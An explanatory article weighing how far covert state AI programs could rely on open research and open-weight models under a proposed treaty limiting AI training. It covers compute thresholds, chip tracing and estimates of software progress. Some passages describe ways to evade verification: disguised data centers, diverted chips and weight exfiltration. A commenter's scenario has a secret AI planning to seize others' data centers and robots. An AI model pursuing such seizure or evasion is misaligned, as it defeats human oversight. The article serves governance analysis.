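# How far hidden AI programs can rely on open research and open-weight models

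## What a hidden AI program is and what it can take for free

A hidden, or covert, AI program is an effort to develop artificial intelligence that its owner, a state or a company, conceals from treaty partners, inspectors or the public. Such programs matter most to people who want governments to limit AI by agreement, because a limit does little if a signatory can secretly break it and keep pace. A program that must stay hidden works with fewer chips and without outside partners. But much of the world's AI research is public, and several companies let anyone download their finished models, so a hidden program can use both to make up for part of its disadvantage. People who study AI agreements disagree about how large that part is, and about whether researchers and companies could shrink it by publishing less.

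A hidden AI program could begin in a state that has signed an agreement limiting AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt work towards AI far smarter than people. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. The state could declare nearly all its chips and send 10,000 undeclared ones to a building that looks like a parts warehouse.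 Its engineers there could still read every paper that the rest of the world publishes.

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the warehouse gets 40% of that in practice, its ten thousand chips pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which helps explain why the draft sets the allowance so low.

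A site of that size is also near the limit of what outsiders can detect. Satellites reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. They also cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could match 15.7 million to an owning company. Some of the rest belong to smaller firms that the researchers know about, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. Those researchers worked from the outside, and governments with customer records and inspectors should do better. A plain disguise seems to work best. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a data center in an ordinary industrial building is much easier to disguise than one on the seabed, because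 equipment arrives in normal shipments and staff come and go unnoticed.

### What secrecy cuts off

AI progress depends on compute (computing power), data and algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to address all three, because gains in one could otherwise make up for limits on another. Secrecy affects some of these inputs much more than others.

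Secrecy restricts access to compute the most. Scher observes that chips and data centers are the only input with a notable physical footprint. A hidden program cannot order them openly, rent them under its own name, or grow large enough to be noticed. Secrecy restricts access to data less, because a hidden program can use the text of the public web like anyone else. However, a program without customers collects no record of how people use its product, and it would struggle to hire large numbers of outside specialists to write training material. That could matter a good deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

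Secrecy has the least effect on algorithms, meaning the design of a model and the procedure for training it. Anyone can read about them, and a small team can invent some. Scher cites an analysis finding that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known detection method could reliably find every cluster that small. But people who train large models report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in big ones, and a hidden program lacks the chips to check an idea at full size.

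The covert penalty is the extra time or computing power a program needs to reach a given capability because it is secret. The proper comparison is with the same state doing the same work openly. If a country would need three years in the open and five in secret, the penalty is two years. The country's distance behind the world's leaders is a separate quantity and may be much greater, since the country may have trailed them before it hid anything.

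### Weights, code and data

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes. The final weights, often hundreds of billions of them, store everything the model has learned.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text or other material. In post-training, developers adjust its weights further with more targeted material, such as examples of good answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Pre-training used to account for most of the improvement from one model to the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from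 post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. Journalists and companies often use "open source" interchangeably with "open-weight", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies the label to AI only if the developer also supplies the full training code and describes the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models people call open source don't meet that standard.

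Open weights give a hidden program a finished model that its engineers can run and retrain for their own ends. They could learn how to make the next one from the training code and data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without that code and data. They also doubt that licences restrain anybody, citing Meta's models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work although Meta's terms forbade it.

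Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied, and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Any later decision to withhold weights therefore affects only unreleased models.

The open frontier is the most capable AI that anyone could build or run using only published methods and released models. The closed frontier is the most capable AI held by developers who release neither their weights nor their methods. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The open frontier may be somewhat ahead of the best downloadable models, because someone with enough chips could combine published methods into a system that nobody has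 released. It is much less certain that the warehouse could do this. It can run an existing model on a modest number of chips, but it may lack the chips to build such a system.

### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress, which many writers call algorithmic progress, lets developers reach the same capability with less computation by using better algorithms and better data. Researchers measure it by the fall in training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues work with a threefold fall each year. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author says the evidence is poor, partly because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. He also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" an inaccurate name.

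Catch-up progress, a related but narrower measure, is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone else has already reached. It may be faster than progress at the leading edge because a follower knows the capability can be reached and can often study the leader's published work or its model's answers.

Chips and software combine in a single quantity, effective compute:

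effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose an open developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, and a hidden program trains one for the same number of weeks on 10,000 chips with software ten times as efficient. The two models should be about equally capable, because the more efficient software makes up for having a tenth as many chips.

That outcome is hard to arrange, though, because developers who read the same papers have the same software efficiency, which leaves the hidden program with a tenth of the effective compute. Public research does raise what the program can achieve with its fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency triples each year, a program with a tenth of the leaders' chips could match today's leading models in about two years. If it grows tenfold each year, the program could do so in one. The leaders would normally have moved on by then, but under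 a treaty that freezes capabilities they would not have, so a program that only follows others could catch up.

The multiplication also assumes that a better method helps equally at every size, but some advances are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the computing power behind them. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design underlying most leading models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Those runs are tiny by present standards, and it is uncertain how the pattern holds at full size. But a program short of chips would get less out of an advance like this than a program with plenty, even if both had access to the same research.

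### The four channels

A hidden program can learn methods from published papers, and also what failed, which is often just as useful. Reading them costs almost nothing and gives an inspector little evidence, since thousands of people read the same papers for innocent reasons.

A hidden program can also use the software and datasets that researchers and companies put online, such as code for spreading a training run over many chips, collections of cleaned text, and tests for measuring a model. A technique that a paper describes in a page may take a team months to get working, and good public code removes much of that labor.

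A hidden program can also use the weights of released models. It can put such a model to work as a programmer or research assistant, or retrain it and avoid the cost of pre-training its own. It can also use the model for distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation works on closed models too, if the program can buy access through a front, but the company selling access may be watching for it.

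The fourth channel is leaked methods, which are free only in the sense that someone else paid for the research. Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods are harder to protect because they also exist in documents, messages and people's memories. RAND, the American research organization, warns that methods can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see. The leak fraction is the share of the leaders' software progress that reaches a hidden program by any route. It ranges from zero, where the program has to discover everything itself, to one, where it knows as much as the leaders and lacks only their chips.

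The program's staff read open research and download models, but they do not publish findings, release models or collaborate with outsiders. Economists would call the program a free rider. It must also stay silent to remain hidden, because publications are evidence. Scher notes that people who defy research limits might give themselves away by publishing or organizing events, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency already combs open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Because the program is silent, no outsider catches its mistakes or improves on its ideas, but it keeps its discoveries to itself while still learning of everyone else's.

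### Where the disagreement lies

Does openness elsewhere reduce the covert penalty? If so, would publication restraint, meaning an agreement or rule to withhold research findings or model weights, raise it again? Even if openness does reduce the penalty, restraint might not reverse the effect, because copies of released weights will stay in circulation and some methods will leak even if nobody publishes them.

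Scher and colleagues think that open research makes it easier to hide an AI program, because every improvement in method reduces the number of chips a secret site needs, so they would restrict research as well as hardware. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, puts more weight on the scarcity of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a program using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off a runaway improvement in AI. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the group also proposes total research transparency, under which nearly all frontier research, though not the weights, would be made public immediately. It argues that the better regulation resulting from open scrutiny would outweigh the help to hidden programs.

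## The case that open research makes hiding cheap

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the November 2025 draft agreement, makes the most detailed argument that governments cannot rely on chip limits alone. The team thinks its proposed halt on work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) may have to last decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on training would not hold for that long if researchers kept improving their methods, because a secret site would need fewer and fewer chips.

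### How a fixed limit loses its force

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that limits the computation used to train new models. Ideally, it would limit what the models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and computation is easier to define and measure. Their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the training compute of strong models from mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

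Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Between that limit and the upper one, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many have public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

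The allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites fits these limits. The team calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The earlier, more cautious calculation gave five years for 10²⁴, but the team assumes less idle time and a less precise number format, in which the chips run about twice as fast. Either way, a forbidden run would be impractically slow for someone who stayed within the allowance.

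All of this holds only for the methods of 2025. At the team's threefold yearly rate of software progress, governments would have to cut the unmonitored allowance to a third each year to keep the same assurance, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and a fifth of one after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so by then inspectors would be monitoring some home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

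Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden drops in the computation needed, which would give governments less warning than a steady decline. They note that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's. One reason they give to expect large gains is that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist.

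Barnett (2026), a member of the MIRI team, comes to a similar conclusion in *The Closing Window*. He thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted a halt to last more than a few months. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. Inspectors can seize a smuggled chip years later, but they can't make people forget a published method. If he is right, the papers researchers publish before any agreement matter as much as those they publish afterwards.

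### How soon others would catch up

Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for matching today's leading models, and the team says it is unclear how long reaching superintelligence would then take. The estimates are also for developers that work openly, with whatever chips they can buy, so a hidden program would presumably take longer.

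In a November 2025 post about countries that stay outside an agreement, MIRI concedes that catching up through software alone would be slow. At the extreme, better algorithms could cancel out the member states' advantage in chips, but a state with little compute would need many years of research to get there. That estimate assumes the state does the research itself. If researchers elsewhere kept publishing, the state could skip much of the work.

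### The article on restricted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the agreement. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its *Article VIII* lists five categories of restricted research:

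- better methods for creating frontier models, including methods that only make AI development or use more efficient;
- distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, and training on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The November draft has four numbered categories, because its opening clause covers other approaches to AI. It narrows the first category to methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed. That wording leaves out small improvements that add up. Twelve published methods that each made training 10% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient, though no single one is dramatic. The officials in charge of the list could redraw the categories to include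 such methods, but they would first have to notice the combined effect.

These officials would work in an international technical body and classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the body's review, and they could not conduct or permit banned research. Neither text settles which topics belong in which class.

Both texts also forbid helping with banned research, including through funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The list is long because people could otherwise split a project between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The ban on helping would also apply to people abroad, so a researcher could not escape it by moving to a country outside the agreement.

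The ban on publishing matters most for a hidden program, because its staff would have fewer new papers to read. The commentary suggests that governments could begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The categories on chips serve a similar purpose, because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is therefore easier to conceal.

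Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. They also admit that a ban is hard to apply when the relevant know-how has already spread through the private sector.

### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only improvements in pre-training. Others arrived at similar numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). But these estimates leave out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

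In December 2025, Scher published a much higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He measured catch-up progress, the kind most relevant to a hidden program. For each model released between 2023 and 2025, he combined Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute with its score on an index that averages ten common tests. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he identified the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. He then drew a line through those models to show how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell.

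The median line fell 16-fold a year. When Scher gave more weight to the scores with better data, the average decline was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At a 60-fold yearly decline, that reduction would take 7.1 months.

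Scher weighed the 60-fold figure alongside other evidence and expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Ho, who led the study behind the threefold figure, has raised his own estimate to tenfold, his best guess in the Epoch AI essay.

These rates have very different consequences for hiding. At threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. The same arithmetic for the other rates, with training runs of equal length, gives:

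| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20-fold | Scher's forecast | 500 | 25 |
| 60-fold | Scher's higher measurement | 170 | 3 |

Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, a site that is easy to find becomes a doubtful case in two years. If it falls 20-fold a year, the site becomes very hard to find in the same time. The table shows the most that open research could help a hidden program, because it assumes that every improvement reaches the program and works as well on a few chips as on many.

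### Objections to the estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's method was unreliable. The lines for different scores gave rates from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. He suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had raised the average. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model look like a great advance.

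Scher recalculated without those two models and got 44-fold for the weighted average and the same 16-fold for the median. Shah withdrew that claim, though he still thought the change notable for so few models. Scher agreed that the results vary too much for confidence in any particular number, but added that even the lower ones mostly exceeded threefold. Of the 12 scores for which he could draw a line, 11 did. His argument that the old figure is too low is therefore stronger than his argument for 60.

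*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used nearly the same method on a different index and got a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold. Ho and colleagues considered this method less reliable than their statistical model, which gave about sixfold, and put it in an appendix. Scher was unpersuaded because the statistical model depends on only 12 AI models, all from Meta's Llama series.

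Test scores can also exaggerate progress. Developers increasingly train models for the tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching its ability. Scher accepted both points as important limitations. Ho thinks they justify lowering estimates of progress only slightly, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. The estimates may need to be lowered further for a hidden program, whose owner presumably wants useful abilities rather than high scores.

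Shah and Scher disagreed more about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models score better for a given amount of training compute because they use more compute each time they run. Scher considers the extra expense minor, citing a study in which an AI system developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost matters for tasks at the edge of what is economically useful. The extra compute would also matter to a hidden program trying to run thousands of copies as researchers on a small stock of chips.

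Selection bias is harder to correct. Parker Whitfill, who has written with Ho on software progress, showed that estimates go wrong if the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, or the least. In a simple simulation the error reached fourfold in either direction, and he found weak evidence that the 2024 study overstated progress by much more than that. Scher's data are also subject to selection bias, because several leading companies do not disclose training compute. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made that line less steep. Shah, by contrast, expected such omissions usually to lower the estimate.

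By the end of the exchange, the two were fairly close. Scher forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute. Shah forecast about a thirteenth and agreed that threefold was too low, but warned that this measure would overstate real catch-up progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. That is roughly in line with these forecasts, but it is weak evidence about training because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

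A larger uncertainty is whether any of these rates would continue during a halt. Researchers achieved them while publishing freely, when trailing developers could train on the outputs of leading models and the compute used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain may result from that growth in compute. If governments capped training everywhere, progress would probably slow even without a ban on papers. But a halt meant to last decades can fail even if progress is slow. If training became only 30% more efficient each year, a program that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 725 after ten years.

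## The case that scarce chips keep a hidden program far behind

The chip counts in MIRI's argument measure the computing power needed to match an existing model. A state hiding a program to gain a decisive advantage would want AI that nobody else had, so it would have to do some of the research itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a small stock of chips would slow that research so much that the program would need more than a decade.

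The project sets out this case in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to forbid runaway improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if one of them cheats as hard as it can.

### How many chips a state could hide

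Governments can control new chips fairly easily because few companies make them. Under the plan, factories would ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the deliveries. Chips already in use are harder to account for, but most are in data centers the size of small cities, and sales records could lead inspectors to others. This explanation comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself on the blog.

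Alexander's figure of 98.5% for the chips that governments could trace is ambiguous, because he applies it first to all existing chips and then to China's alone. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the untraceable 1.5% would be 3 million. If China owned a tenth of the total, 1.5% of its stock would be 300,000.

The project's supplement on covert projects uses the world total. It estimates how much computing power China could divert if it started a year before the deal and left the United States without unambiguous evidence. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That median makes no allowance for the chance that someone discovers the program later. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the authors assume a smaller program of about 500,000. Since about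 half of the world's chips work on AI research in the scenario, the shares are:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of all 200 million | Share of the 100 million used for research |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the scenario's hidden program) | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 million (median estimate for diversion) | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 3 million (1.5% of all chips) | 1.5% | 3% |

About 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centers large enough for governments to declare, according to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

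Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about tracing. They think researchers could find owners for many of the 4.5 million chips with no known owner, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, roughly 5% of the chips produced and more than three times Alexander's figure. Governments should be able to trace more. They also think a state would struggle to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule it out. The hidden program in the scenario would need five such sites, or many smaller ones.

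### Why research needs chips too

Even 500,000 chips is fifty times as many as in the warehouse that worries MIRI, yet the AI Futures Project still expects the hidden program to be slow. This baffled a reader who commented on the project's announcement. As the reader understood the scenario, an unrestrained race would reach superintelligence in 2031, while a hidden program that continued after the pause took full effect in 2030 would get there in about 2044. The reader asked why one year of work would take the program more than ten years when it could see virtually all the published methods.

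One author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden program has far less of it. A program needs chips long before it trains its final model. Researchers can't reliably work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. They start with small models, which take less compute, but the results often don't hold for larger ones, so they have to repeat the promising tests at larger sizes.

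Suppose a serious test takes a million chips for a month. The open projects, with 100 million chips, could run a hundred tests at once, or 1,200 a year. The hidden program, with half a million, would need two months for each test and would finish six a year if it did nothing else. This comparison somewhat overstates its handicap, because it only needs methods that work on half a million chips and could run smaller tests. But it would also need the same chips to train and run models. The authors expect AI systems to take over much of the research as superintelligence approaches, so a program with few chips would also have fewer researchers.

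Taking fourteen years instead of one is a large delay, but much smaller than the 200-fold gap in research chips would suggest. This is partly because no single company in a race would have all 100 million chips. Extra chips probably also bring diminishing returns, since researchers run the most promising experiments first. The hidden program also gets some of its methods from outside, and the author who replied said the delay depends partly on how much software progress leaks to it.

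The delay only has to last until inspectors can be sure there is no hidden program. The authors expect inspectors to be very confident of this by 2040, thanks to better ways of auditing AI systems and reliable lie detectors. One author puts the chance of reliable lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world like the scenario's. The authors are less sure about detection without lie detectors, but they still think inspectors would very likely find a program of this size.

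### Wear and resupply

Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter believed most fail after about five years and didn't recall the authors addressing this. The five-year figure is only an impression, but the effect could be large. If half the chips failed every five years, a program that started with 500,000 would have 125,000 after ten. Its engineers could run the chips less hard to make them last longer, but would get less work out of them.

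Meanwhile, the rest of the world would keep adding chips. Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that if a deal broke down, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began. A program with 0.25% of the total at the start would then have between 0.0025% and 0.025%, not counting any chip failures.

This argument assumes that the program can't buy replacement chips, but current export controls don't prevent such purchases. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, although the United States has controlled their export since 2022. Kondi used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to map the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

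The plan should be harder to evade than these controls, because China would have agreed to it and auditors would follow chips from the factory. But a Chinese government running a secret program would not want to enforce the rules against itself, so American auditors inside Chinese factories would have to keep catching diverted chips for more than ten years.

### Growing by adding chips

According to the scenario, AI progress should come mostly from more computing power. Governments let AI improve during the early 2030s up to a ceiling that they raise together, and they steer companies towards bigger training runs instead of better algorithms. A hidden program can copy a published algorithm, but it would need its own chips to match a bigger training run.

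Suppose open developers increase their effective compute a hundredfold over ten years. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips could share only the part of that gain that came from published methods. The program could gain up to a hundredfold if the whole increase came from methods, up to tenfold if methods and extra chips contributed tenfold each, and nothing if it all came from extra chips.

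The authors don't expect to stop all software progress, because they think AI safety research will unavoidably produce some. They would have regulators steer companies towards the kinds that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for post-training, software designed together with particular hardware, and advances that depend on large scale. New model designs and better optimization algorithms spread much more easily.

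One commenter felt "a lot of despair" about whether regulators could slow software progress. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that is supposed to make its AI smoother to use, but the dataset also makes the AI subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of an unrelated environmental concern. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. The commenter thought governments could slow software progress by a factor of two at most, but trusted them more to control chips, factories and the machines that equip them, because these are physical objects.

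Adding chips also creates a danger. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026), one of the authors, mentions a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the owners of that compute could turn it to AI research and race faster than before. The authors propose that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centers. To make this possible without bloodshed or a world war, the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada.

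Some commenters would cut the supply of chips instead and let researchers continue their work. One thought this would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases, and another wanted governments to dismantle chip factories. An author replied that dismantling the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden program would then be more of a threat. A program with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have vastly more. If the world had stopped making advanced chips, the same program might make its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient during a decade of slow negotiations, and then be within a few years of automating its research.

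The commenter who favored dismantling was unconvinced and put the chance that spies would uncover such a program above 70%. The commenter also thought that Plan A would be more vulnerable. A state that secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to seize a few percent of the world's enormous data centers, then connect the AI to an existing economy of robots and drones. In a world with few chips and robots, it would have much less to seize. This is a serious problem for the policy, because growing by compute keeps a hidden program's share small only if the program can't take over other people's chips.

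### Doubts about the estimate

The team doesn't treat its estimate of more than a decade as settled. Larsen writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they worked on the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal and might find new ways to deter or detect such projects.

The estimate also depends on when the agreement starts. One author thinks the prospects are very good if it begins a year before AI can fully automate programming, as it does in the scenario. Hidden programs would be much more worrying if it began after that point, presumably because the cheating state could hide a capable AI workforce along with the chips.

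The commenters' main objection is that powerful AI may not always need so many chips. One reader thinks that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects the key advance to come from people experimenting with toy models. Byrnes thinks that once others knew the method, tens of thousands of them could probably train superintelligence from scratch.

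Another reader compared the hidden program's chips with human brains. The reader assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, so 1.5 million H100s would equal more than a million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but if this one is even roughly right, the program would have plenty of hardware and lack only the method.

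A commenter who defended the scenario said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. Another first argued that a model's size limits its ability however efficiently it learns, but withdrew the point after noticing that the scenario holds back software progress while chips accumulate, so a breakthrough would have a larger effect.

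Open developers would also benefit from a breakthrough, and would still have at least 200 times as many research chips as the hidden program. But the agreement would require them to stop at the ceiling, and the hidden program would not stop there. If the new method made superintelligence possible with 500,000 chips, the program could get there first despite being far behind in every other respect. In the scenario, any hidden projects would get a new approach immediately, and nobody could undo this.

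Alexander writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks that point could be a few decades away and that the countries should get what they want from the deal before then.

One commenter wanted governments to monitor the assumption directly. If better algorithms kept allowing ordinary hardware to run the previous year's best models, that would be the main warning that the agreement was failing. Scher's estimates of catch-up progress suggest the warning might come early.

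## The case for publishing research even though hidden programs will read it

The AI Futures Project expects a shortage of chips to hold back a hidden program for more than a decade, so it is willing to let that program read almost everything. It considers bad regulation a greater danger.

One member of the team roughly estimates a 10% chance that a hidden program reaches the level of top human experts unnoticed before 2040, and a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then. A deal can fail for many reasons besides bad regulation, but these estimates help explain why the team worries less about the hidden part of the world than the open part.

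### What may leave the data center

The project compares four arrangements, which differ mainly in what may leave the research data centers, where companies train models and run experiments. Customers would use finished models in separate data centers that release only the models' answers. The weights would stay secret in all four arrangements, because a hidden program with a stolen leading model would advance much faster.

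The authors recommend total research transparency. Code, experimental results, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database inside the data center, and anyone could request anything in it. The weights, records of the models' internal activity, some datasets and some training settings would go into a second database that no person could read directly. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the data center and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as a company's own staff.

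The operators would limit outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the weights. People would bid for the capacity, and everything they took out would also go into a free public archive. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. That seems optimistic if the limit is the only safeguard, because a model with a trillion one-byte weights could be copied out in about twelve days if nothing else used the link. Models of the 2030s may be far larger, and a thief would have to outbid other users and disguise the weights, so the auction and the public archive probably matter more than the limit.

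Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site with the chips, alongside American and Chinese auditors. Weights could leave for the customers' data centers, and reports could leave once both governments had approved them, perhaps with parts blacked out. The researchers could also go home occasionally, and the authors expect most leaks to happen this way, because people can often memorize a new method.

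Algorithmic security would stop all reports, even approved ones, because an insider could hide pieces of the weights in them. It would also keep the researchers and auditors on site, with no way to communicate with anyone outside. Only the weights could leave. Governments and the public would then have to trust the auditors, since too little information would come out for anyone else to check their judgment.

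A shutdown would ban large-scale AI research, as MIRI proposes, so that research would produce no new methods that could leak. In the scenario, governments do this for about six months in 2029. Plan A depends on companies continuing to train new models, so the project treats a longer shutdown as a separate alternative, Plan S. One author told a commenter that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

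### How much would reach a hidden program

The authors' best guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these estimates very rough, note that they are not security experts, and want experts to make their own estimates, including of how long a method takes to leak. The delay matters a good deal because a method that arrives five years late is much less useful.

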